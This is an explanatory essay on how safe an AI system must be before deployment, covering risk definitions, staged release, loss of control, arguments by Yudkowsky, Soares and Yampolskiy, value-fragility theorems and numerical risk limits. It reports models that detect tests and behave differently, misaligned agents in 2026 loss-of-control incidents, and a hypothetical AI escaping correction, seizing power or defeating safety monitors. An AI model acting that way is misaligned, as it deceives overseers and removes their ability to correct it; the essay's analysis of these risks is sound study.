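# Must AI Be Perfectly Safe Before Deployment? Acceptable Risk When the Assumptions Are Uncertain

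## What it means to call an AI system safe enough to deploy

Acceptable risk in AI is the question of how much danger may remain in a system when it is deployed. Engineers face the same question with bridges, medicines and aircraft, none of which is free of danger. The question is harder for AI because the term covers such different systems. It includes chatbots, whose mistakes users can often correct in a minute, and self-driving cars. It also includes systems not yet built that would be more capable than any human, and whose first serious error might leave no one able to correct it. Writers disagree sharply about how safe such a system would have to be before anyone may switch it on, partly because they differ on facts and values and partly because they use "safe" in different senses.

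There is no settled meaning of "safe" for an AI system. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists several that participants used at the US National Science Foundation workshop. In one, a drone is safe if it never hits the ceiling. In another, a neural network is safe if malicious changes to its input do not cause it to make errors. In a third, a system that works among people is safe only if it can explain its behaviour and its limits to them.

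### Risk and residual risk

Engineers usually define safety in terms of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm.

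Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, work through the case of a driverless car and a pedestrian. A car that brakes too late does harm only if somebody is in front of it and the attempt to avoid the collision fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that the braking fault shows up once in 10,000 hours of driving, that a pedestrian is in the car's path one hundredth of the time, and that half of these encounters end in a collision. If the three are independent, the car hits someone about once in two million hours. The risk also depends on how severe the harm is, which could range from a bruise to death.

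Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. ISO and IEC hold that every product has some, so they define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They advise against the adjective "safe", preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers tend to take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. An acceptable risk is a residual risk that a stated standard permits someone to run or to impose on others. Stating the standard is the difficult part. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not fully determine how to make that judgment.

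### Four standards of safety

The most demanding standard is that the system cannot fail at all. Nolte and colleagues call this an absolute notion of safety and find it in dictionaries and some legal usage, whereas engineers take for granted that no complex system is infallible. A self-driving car on public roads could not meet this standard, because its designers cannot foresee every situation, and a car that drove cautiously enough to make up for this would not be much use as transport.

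Demanding mathematical proof that a system is safe is different from demanding perfect safety. A proof shows that a system has some property, provided that the world matches the description from which the proof starts. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from computer memory. An engineer might prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a particular memory cell. An attacker can still alter it using a technique called rowhammer, in which rapid changes to the cells on either side electromagnetically disturb the one in the middle. The proof's logic was sound, but it relied on the unverified assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. An unverified assumption is a claim on which the argument for safety depends and which nobody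 has tested under the conditions that matter.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, argues that evidence can refute a claim of safety but never establish it absolutely, and that the claim holds only relative to the assumptions and system model that the analysts used. These limits also apply to proofs of safety.

A third standard requires a very low probability of catastrophe rather than certainty that none will occur. Applying it means specifying a degree of harm and the highest acceptable probability of it, as several dangerous industries already do. AI companies have been vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' published safety policies, gives one developer 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but had not defined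 the phrase. The assessors wanted it to state a maximum risk, using a probability and a measure of severity such as lives lost or economic damage.

The remaining standard permits a risk if the benefit justifies it. This can lead to the opposite decision from a fixed limit on probability. A drug that kills one patient in twenty would exceed almost any such limit, yet a doctor may rightly offer it to someone who will otherwise die within weeks. A useless gadget with a tiny chance of causing a fire would fall within the limit but has no benefit to justify the risk. Nolte and colleagues note that the public accepts some risk from technology as long as it sees enough benefit. Van Lier and colleagues add that it is not enough for the total benefit to outweigh the total risk, because a system may place the whole burden on workers or on vulnerable users who had no say.

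People who confuse these standards can end up arguing against a claim their opponents did not make. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares is among the bleakest warnings about advanced AI, but *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* asks for neither perfection nor proof, and it approves of society taking justified risks. It claims that disaster is the default result of building a superintelligence with present knowledge. That claim may be wrong, but the natural reply that nothing is ever perfectly safe does not address it.

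### Alignment and superintelligence

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that the leading companies have not yet found a clear method for training models that reliably do this.

An aligned system is not necessarily safe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to equating the two, because safety engineers also look for harm that a system may do while working exactly as intended. In one example, a driverless car must get into the correct lane before a turn. It can do so perfectly and still cut off another driver, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force anyone else to speed up, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

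Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) adds the ability to act in the physical world to this definition, and distinguishes superintelligence from the chatbots in use when it was written. Khlaaf's distinction also applies to superintelligence. Nielsen worries most about the power such a machine would give people. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks the machine for a virus, and it does as the user intends and provides one.

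### The stages of deployment

Deployment means using an AI system where its actions have real effects, including inside the company that built it. It seldom happens on a single day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and notes that they overlap in practice.

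Few people are at risk during training as long as the model has no outside connections. Once a training run gives the model live tools and network access, its actions can have real effects, and deployment has begun by the definition above.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced AI systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Safeguards there are often weaker. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems with permission to change experimental code or start training runs. The employees who use these systems at least know what they are working with, but outsiders may still bear the consequences. Pistillo and colleagues trace the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 to internal deployment, and the targets of misaligned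 agents have included government websites and other companies. Kwon and Casper found that the Californian and New York laws on advanced AI explicitly address internal use, while a proposed federal act would be enforced only when a system leaves the company.

A developer may release a system to some people before others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, restricted access and hosted access. With hosted access, the model stays on servers that the provider controls, so the provider can still cut off a customer or withdraw a faulty version. General release puts the public at risk, including people who never use the product. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, is a permanent form of general release, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall them. A system may therefore be safe enough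 for a hundred supervised employees to use but not for a hundred customers, or safe enough to run on the developer's own servers but not to offer as a download.

### A chatbot, a car and a superintelligence

Three failures show how much hangs on the kind of system.

| Failure | People at risk | Does anyone notice? | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | The user, and whoever relies on the answer | Often, if the user checks | Usually |
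| A driverless car kills a passer-by | People on the road nearby | Yes, at once | Not for the victim, but the maker can correct or withdraw the other cars |
| A superintelligence escapes correction | Everyone | Perhaps only when it is too late | No |

The case in the first row is riskier than it looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people who use general-purpose AI at close to a billion, so one fault can mislead a great many people, including some who asked for medical advice. The report also describes early evidence that heavy reliance on these systems encourages people to trust their output without much scrutiny, which makes errors harder to catch. Still, each wrong answer is a separate event, and the developer can change the system the following week.

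A self-driving car can kill a passer-by who never agreed to take part in an experiment. That death can't be undone, although the car's design can still be fixed. The United Nations and European rules that Nolte and colleagues reviewed give regulators a benchmark: a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competent and careful human driver. The comparison makes sense because the car and the human do the same job on the same roads, and because officials can count recorded crashes.

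Nothing comparable exists for a superintelligence, and the third row describes a hypothetical event. Researchers call this type of event loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Those two cases are very different, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that distinguishes them. "Bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people can contain with difficulty, whereas "strict" loss of control is permanent. Only strict loss of control belongs in the table. It need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive but remain powerless. Catastrophic failure here therefore means an irreversible failure that kills or disempowers people on a vast scale.

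Misalignment is also hard to detect. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Human review is limited too. At Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about fifty.

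One standard cannot serve for all three because the same failure rate can have very different consequences. A chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong makes about a thousand errors in every million answers, but its developer can respond to complaints and make changes while the service continues. Now suppose that a thousand superintelligent systems are deployed one after another, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent, and developers could not then fix the problem in a later version. A ban on any possible failure would keep every chatbot and driverless car out of use, but the tolerance for frequent small errors that suits a chatbot would be reckless for a machine that nobody could correct.

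van Lier and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from considerations of this sort. They hold that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair, while a low probability does not make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable. The first half is common ground. The second would rule out any numerical limit on catastrophic risk, however strict, and many people who take the danger seriously would not go so far.

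### Four positions and five questions

Writers have taken four main positions. The first is that a superintelligence needs near-flawless safety before deployment, with every critical assumption verified. The second is that developers should have to show that the probability of catastrophe is below an explicit limit. The third is that developers should deploy in stages and correct errors as they appear. The fourth is that delay means lost lives, because people keep dying from causes that advanced AI might help to prevent.

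Views on when an AI system is safe enough to deploy differ on five questions. Can anyone show in advance, by proof or by testing, that a system is safe? How should one estimate risk when the argument for safety may be wrong? Which decision rule should apply when the probabilities are unreliable? Whose interests count, and who may accept the risk on behalf of everyone else? Do partial safety measures, or restraint by a single developer, make the world safer?

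## The case for near-flawless safety before deployment

Engineers usually make a machine safe by learning from the failures of earlier versions. The case for near-flawless safety begins with the claim that nobody can do this with a superintelligence, because the failure would kill the people who needed to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares have developed this argument furthest, although they ask for less than some people who share their fears.

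### The first attempt

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. During Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so its developers can watch it go wrong and try again. During After, one or more AIs could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align the system during Before in a way that still holds during After.

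The most important difference between safety tests and the real situation is that people can still stop the AI during the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such tests to making a co-worker, Bob, mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave very well in the town, where the residents are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job. His good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

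Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing it has a chance to seize power, and train it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI dim enough to fall for fake weapons differs from the AI that matters, which will have real ones. Developers could also study the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, and another of how its thinking changes as it grows more capable or designs its own successors. Nobody can test either theory under the relevant conditions until the AI has a real opportunity to seize power. Some models can already recognise when they are being tested, which is part of this difficulty.

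Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to argue that a long record of successful tests is limited evidence of safety under new conditions. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to a distant planet at close to the speed of light, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Physicists who know only Newton's mechanics would fail despite its enormous body of correct predictions, because Newton's laws break down at such speeds. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would have had to forbid the delivery because of them.

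The example shows that a well-tested theory can fail outside the range of its tests, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Engineers have also built space probes that worked on the first try in places where nobody could test them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant this and credit these successes to robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they think AI research lacks.

The case for near-flawless safety assumes that developers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, that the methods must then work, without a full test, on a system that could, and that nobody would survive an error. If all of this is true, any unverified assumption could prove false and cause the methods to fail, and developers would find out too late to replace it.

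Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can gather all sorts of information from systems that are not yet dangerous. He also considers the problem solvable in principle, guessing that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He worries that researchers will have to discover the textbook's contents without the century of failed attempts that would normally produce them.

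### Security mindset

Yudkowsky borrowed his way of thinking about assumptions from computer security. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a security professional explains why a program that never fails by accident may still be easy to break. A program that takes in one kilobyte of input at a time has roughly 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs. If 10<sup>100</sup> of these make it misbehave and a billion random inputs arrive every second, the expected wait for a bad one is about 10<sup>2291</sup> seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program can search for a bad input, and may find one.

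Any process that selects for the rare cases in which a system fails is dangerous, even without malice. A powerful AI searching for the best way to reach a goal is such a process, so a low failure rate under random conditions is weak evidence of how a system will perform under that kind of search.

The dialogue distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from the deeper skill of asking what happens if part of one's own reasoning is mistaken, and removing assumptions wherever possible. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so he encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. He could then encrypt that key, hide a second one, and so on, but the extra keys would add little, because an attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. A better programmer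 stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check against but cannot easily reverse, so that security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

Yudkowsky applies the same method to AI. A colleague once told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power very quickly while running overnight. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess. The system could measure its own improvement and, if it passed a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer had checked it. It could also wait for permission before using any new ability, so that it couldn't use one while its operator was asleep.

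These arguments call for strictness with systems whose failures are ruinous, but they do not demand absolute security. MIRI's dialogue recommends keeping further lines of defence in case the main one fails, and grants that people with the right mindset sometimes build insecure systems. Its sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, even endorses fixing bugs as they show up when a software failure would destroy nothing important.

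### Who asks for perfection

Yudkowsky's threshold for a tolerable outcome is surprisingly lax. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some vital task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought anyone who got that far could probably bring the chance below 5 per cent with slightly more effort. In a magazine article the following year, he asked for "not perfect safety" but safety in the sense of not killing literally everyone, and thought even this could reasonably take thirty years or more.

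He and Soares do not demand proof either. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they compare present AI development to a car careening toward a cliff, not one with faulty seatbelts, to show how large they think the danger is. A passenger in the first car can shout "stop" without holding any view about how safe cars in general should be.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes researchers who set a higher bar by asking for mathematical proofs of safety before anyone launched a self-improving AI. They feared that without proof, designers would wrongly assume that goals which looked safe in training would remain safe elsewhere. Critics preferred to steer the AI's goals towards safety while it improved.

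Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he and Spellchecker compare failures of narrow AI to ordinary security breaches, which are moderately serious but recoverable. A single failure of a superintelligence might be unrecoverable. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to aim for zero, which they call unachievable.

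In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concluded that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that controlling one would be like building a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with the perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he said the machine must never make a single mistake, however capable it becomes, however often it improves itself, and even if someone hacks it. Even a system that is 99.9999 per cent safe fails this requirement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his reasoning into premises, one of which is that meeting this requirement is equivalent to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

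Yampolskiy sets the standard to argue that nobody can meet it, and that nobody should therefore build the machine. When an interviewer from Info-Tech Research Group asked why he was not completely certain of disaster, he answered that one of his arguments might contain a mistake.

In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tam Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, recounts an exchange about perfection with Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI. Hunt assumed that every available safety measure works only with some probability and that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small, so he asked Leike about the need for essentially perfect solutions. Leike replied that the real world contains no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that the bar depends on how the technology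 develops. Hunt then asked what would happen if AI leapt to superintelligence before any strong solution existed, and Leike replied that Hunt already knew the answer.

Leike is right that nobody achieves perfection, and a standard that nothing can meet does not help anyone choose between two designs. But he did not say how safe a system must be, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has met the standard. Hunt's premise that a superintelligence would exploit every hole holds only if it is trying to get out, which means that its alignment has already failed. He also assumes that the leap would come essentially overnight, leaving no time for repairs.

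Hunt and Yampolskiy disagree about whether imperfect work is worth doing. Yampolskiy thought it might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, while Hunt suggested an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Yudkowsky's sequel on security explains why the starting odds matter. If the odds against a project are a million to one, making success five times likelier still leaves them at 200,000 to one. If a project has a 15 per cent chance of success, extra effort could plausibly double it.

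### Multiplying small doubts

Yudkowsky would tolerate a large residual risk, yet he insists that critical assumptions be very solid. Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a safety plan rests on twenty independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, and fails if any one of them is false. The chance that all twenty hold is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, so the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed even if engineers are confident about every assumption. For the whole plan to be 95 per cent reliable, each assumption would have to be about 99.7 per cent likely to be true. For the plan to be 99.9 per cent reliable, each would have to be about 99.995 per cent likely.

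The result depends heavily on the assumptions being independent. If the twenty assumptions are either all true or all false, the plan has a 95 per cent chance of success. If exactly one must be false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each is still 95 per cent likely to be true, but the plan is certain to fail. The twenty separate probabilities are therefore consistent with any chance of success from 0 to 95 per cent.

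Repeated use magnifies small risks in a similar way. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. If the failures are a chatbot's wrong answers, the harms add up, so halving the failure rate halves the damage.

If one failure is enough to end everything, the chance of any failure matters, not the total number. If each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of getting through a billion uses without one is effectively zero. Keeping the chance of any failure over those billion uses below 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about one in 100 billion. In this sense, "99 per cent safe" is far too little for Yampolskiy.

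The calculation assumes that any failure could be catastrophic, but most failures of even a very capable system would be harmless, because most tasks give it no way to cause a catastrophe. The calculation also treats failures as random. An AI that misbehaved only when it had a real chance to seize power would behave perfectly over a billion ordinary uses, and that record would be no evidence of what it would do when the chance arrived.

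Another difficulty for Yampolskiy is that he infers that control will fail from the claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. He is right that any constant risk eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 39 per cent in a century and 92 per cent in five centuries. But the risk could fall over time. If it began at 0.5 per cent a year and halved every decade, the total chance of catastrophe would stay below 10 per cent for ever. Nobody could guarantee permanent safety in that case, but control would very probably never fail.

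### When values are nearly right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how an AI whose values are very close to ours can still fail to produce results very close to what we want.

Cross and colleagues model the world as being in one of a set of states, X. A function f gives the value that humans place on each state. Training produces an AI with its own function, g. Its developers cannot make g identical to f, but they can guarantee that the two are similar by some measure. Once deployed, the AI pushes the world towards states where g is high, and as its power grows without limit, it reaches the states where g is highest. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if this drives f to its lowest possible value. This technical definition can also cover smaller failures, such as a train crash or a bad restaurant.

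In the first version of the model, f and g assign a value between 0 and 1 to each of a finite number of states, and developers guarantee that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans prefer some states to others but consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic g exists whenever the guarantee allows f and g to differ on even one of the |X| states, that is, whenever β is at least 1/|X|.

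Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. Humans assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two cases where one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. An AI that agrees on the first three but assigns the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one of the four states, but it will crash the trains. With twenty switches there are more than a million states, so developers would have to guarantee an error rate below one in a million to rule out such an AI. They can tolerate a higher error rate if humans regard many states as perfect, because a catastrophic AI must then misjudge all of those states as well as the worst one. With 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, and at least three different levels of value, the error rate they must stay below rises from 0.1 per cent to 10.1 per cent.

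In the second version, states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. Developers guarantee that f and g seldom differ by more than a set tolerance across randomly sampled states. However strict this guarantee is, some catastrophic g satisfies it. Adding a very thin spike to the human values at the worst state produces such a g, because the AI then rates that state as the best. Random sampling will almost never land on the spike, but a powerful optimiser will go directly to it. Similarly, in the security example, a search finds bad inputs even though they are extremely rare.

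The third version gives the AI all the attributes that humans care about, and only the trade-offs between them are imprecise. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The guarantee does ensure that the AI ends up at a point where nobody could improve one attribute without making another worse. How bad that point can be depends on which combinations of attributes are physically possible, and Cross and colleagues admit that the sets of combinations that permit total catastrophe are not very natural.

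They also acknowledge the main limit of their theorems, which prove that catastrophic value functions exist but not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spiked function as unnatural, and expect that under a strong guarantee the most natural functions would be well aligned with humanity. To calculate the probability of catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible g, which their model does not include. The theorems therefore support part of the case for near-flawless safety. An AI that agrees with people in 99.99 per cent of sampled cases could still cause a disaster, though this may be very unlikely.

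The theorems also assume an AI that optimises without limit, and Cross and colleagues suggest not building one. A "quantiliser" picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. If the spike covers one option in a million and the quantiliser picks from the top tenth, it will hit the spike once in 100,000 choices on average. That is much safer than hitting it every time, but a machine that makes billions of choices would still hit it many thousands of times.

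### Must every assumption hold?

Critics of the first-attempt argument question whether every assumption in a safety plan has to be true. Suppose a developer runs three independent monitors, each of which catches 80 per cent of sabotage attempts, and shuts the system down if any of them raises an alarm. All three miss an attempt only 0.8 per cent of the time. The assumptions are redundant, so the plan still works if two of the three are false.

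The natural reply is the example of the seven hidden keys. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI has some ability its developers never thought of, and that this ability defeats all three monitors together. The chance of missing an attempt rises to about 5.8 per cent, and a hundred more monitors of the same kind could not bring it below 5 per cent. Redundancy protects against separate weaknesses but does little about a mistake the designers repeated in every monitor. How much a real safety plan gains from its layers depends on how different they are, which somebody has to establish case by case.

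A second objection concerns the gap between Before and After. Every test differs from real use in some way, yet carmakers still learn a good deal from crash tests, so anyone who says that a method will fail After has to name the difference that will make it fail. Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is that the AI will have a real chance to take over. Their critics reply that this is dangerous mainly if the AI is already working against its developers, and that researchers may be able to study and correct such hostility in AIs too weak to act on it. Those who favour staged release build on this reply.

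Yudkowsky replies that too much will change at once. He imagines two dozen differences between the systems that researchers can study safely and the first one that could kill them. Researchers notice early signs of twelve, foresee another six and reproduce them in the laboratory, but no one foresees the last six. He concludes that if a third of the researchers' solutions fail under those six surprises, everyone dies. The critics see no reason to expect six surprises at the same moment, since machine learning does not normally change in so many sudden jumps. They add that if two thirds of the solutions still work, that could be enough, provided that they back one another up. Yudkowsky offers his figures as an illustration, without measurements, so the disagreement is about how gradual the transition will be and how varied the safeguards are.

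### The argument for disaster is also a chain

Multiplying probabilities makes safety plans look fragile, but it can also make predictions of doom look unlikely. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists five things that must all happen before a misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and estimates the probability of each given the earlier ones. The product is 2.6 per cent. The last column of the table keeps three of the critic's figures and raises the other two, for a reason explained below.

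| Step towards disaster | Critic's estimate | If failures go together |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail too | 30% | 60% |
| Near-misses do not lead people to shut the AI down | 40% | 70% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% | 9.1% |

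The critic adds that even someone who gave every step a 90 per cent probability would arrive at only 59 per cent, well short of the near-certainty in the book's title. This is a fair point, because to be nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to be extremely confident about every step or deny that the steps are separate.

They have some grounds for denying it, because the steps are correlated. If ordinary training fails to align an AI, the most likely explanation is that alignment is hard, so the sophisticated methods are more likely to fail too. An AI that defeated both may also be good at hiding its near-misses. The critic's figures are meant to account for this, but it is easy to set them too low by considering each step on its own. Raising just two of them, as in the last column, more than triples the result. The second row is also doubtful. The critic trusts ordinary training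 partly because the models in use at the time seemed friendly, and the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 weaken that evidence.

Yudkowsky and the critic both multiply probabilities, but they reach opposite conclusions because they list different things. Yudkowsky lists the assumptions that must all hold for a safety plan to work, so each new item makes survival less likely. The critic lists the barriers that must all fail for disaster to strike, so each new item makes survival more likely. Neither list is the right one by default, because a false assumption leads to catastrophe only if no barrier catches the error, and a barrier helps only if it does not rest on the same false assumption.

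Even the critic's own estimate of 2.6 per cent is very high by the standards of other technologies. If "disempowered" meant "killed", it would amount to about 208 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The critic calls the estimate rosy compared with those of others who have studied the matter, and likens humanity's position to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. The critic also puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps a further 8 per cent. The critic still rejects the book's view that only a ban can help, and wants far more work on alignment instead.

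## The case for an explicit limit on acceptable risk

Judging whether a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe is too high requires a standard. Supporters of an explicit limit want society to state that standard before anyone deploys a powerful AI, and the developer to show that the probability of catastrophe is below it. They accept that some danger will remain, as regulators of airliners, dams and nuclear plants do.

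A limit above zero can still be very strict. Dangerous industries typically work with limits between one in 10,000 and one in a billion. Yudkowsky's threshold of just under 50 per cent is far looser, although accidents in those industries would kill a tiny fraction of the billion people he had in mind.

### Where the numbers come from

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts by studying people's behaviour. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that people tolerate risks roughly a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them, as the owners of a power station do. On this reasoning, AI should meet the stricter standard, because most of the people it could endanger have not chosen the risk.

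People may put up with a risk that they would not accept if they had a choice. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a community may go along with a technology because it lacks information or has no realistic alternative. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people choose between options, each with its own benefits, costs and risk, so whether a level of risk is acceptable depends on what comes with it and what the alternatives are. A numerical limit is therefore a judgment about a whole class of options, such as airliners, which regulators make once so that nobody has to reargue it for every new aircraft.

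*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites several of these limits, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), written for the forum LessWrong, lists many more.

| Activity | Event | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Technical failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
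| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Koessler and colleagues |
| US nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year | Zamalloa-Chion |
| US rocket launches | Harm to the most exposed member of the public | 1 in a million per launch | Zamalloa-Chion |
| US hospitals | Sudden and widespread structural failure, earthquakes aside | 1 in 10 million per year | Zamalloa-Chion |
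| Impurities in medicines | Extra lifetime risk of cancer | 1 in 100,000 | Zamalloa-Chion |

The launch rules reflect Starr's distinction, though with a much smaller gap than he found. They allow the most exposed launch worker to face a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the limit for the public.

The limits in the table cover different events over different periods, so they do not rank the industries by strictness. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives another US limit for aircraft, a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight-hour. That is 10,000 times looser than the figure in the table, but it counts deaths, while the table's figure covers a type of technical failure. A limit for AI would also need to specify the event, the period and whose risk it covers. If it allowed each developer a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, ten developers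 could together run a yearly risk of about one in 100,000.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Risks between the two British nuclear figures are neither unacceptable nor broadly acceptable, and an operator must make them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than its safety benefit is worth. Suppose a plant has a one-in-50,000 yearly risk of killing a neighbour, and a new valve would halve it. Although the plant is already within the upper limit, the operator must still fit the valve if it costs £10,000, but perhaps not if it costs £1 billion.

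The rule gives operators a reason to reduce risk below the limit. Zamalloa-Chion notes that US guidelines for dams now apply the rule at every level of risk, even the lowest.

Without an upper limit, however, the rule would permit almost any risk. If nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safer at reasonable cost, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would count as "as low as reasonably practicable". Van Lier and colleagues argue that using every available safety measure does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The British scheme avoids this problem by forbidding a plant to run if its risk is above the upper limit, however expensive that risk would be to reduce.

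For AI, the rule's effect would depend largely on how it treats delay. Waiting five years for better methods might greatly reduce the risk, but a company that feared losing to a rival would probably call the wait impracticable.

### Large accidents and small ones

Safety standards usually require lower probabilities for worse outcomes. In US aviation guidance, as Zamalloa-Chion summarises it, a fault that slightly increases the crew's workload may have a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 per flight-hour. A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must stay below one in a billion.

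The limit on acceptable risk can also depend on how much warning a failure gives. US building standards allow an ordinary home a yearly chance of about one in 33,000 of a structural failure that is neither sudden nor widespread. For a failure that is both, the limit is about one in 1.4 million, some forty times stricter. People have time to leave a house that cracks slowly. Similarly, an AI failure that left people time to respond could have a looser limit than one that did not.

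For dams and floods, some authorities draw a curve that sets the highest permitted yearly probability of an accident according to how many people it would kill. In an invented example, an accident that kills ten people may have a yearly probability of at most one in 10,000. One possible curve keeps the expected number of deaths constant, so the limit for an accident that kills N people is 0.001/N. The limit for an accident that kills 100 people is then one in 100,000. A steeper curve, 0.01/N<sup>2</sup>, would lower that limit to one in a million.

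Under the steeper curve, a hundred deaths in one accident count as worse than the same number spread across many accidents. This preference can lead to more deaths. If a government spends most of a fixed safety budget on preventing one large accident, more people may die in the small accidents it neglected. The milder curve avoids this problem because every expected death has the same weight.

### One in a million for eight billion people

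The British figure for a broadly acceptable risk of death is one in a million per year. If a regulator applied it to the risk that AI imposes on each of the world's 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year.

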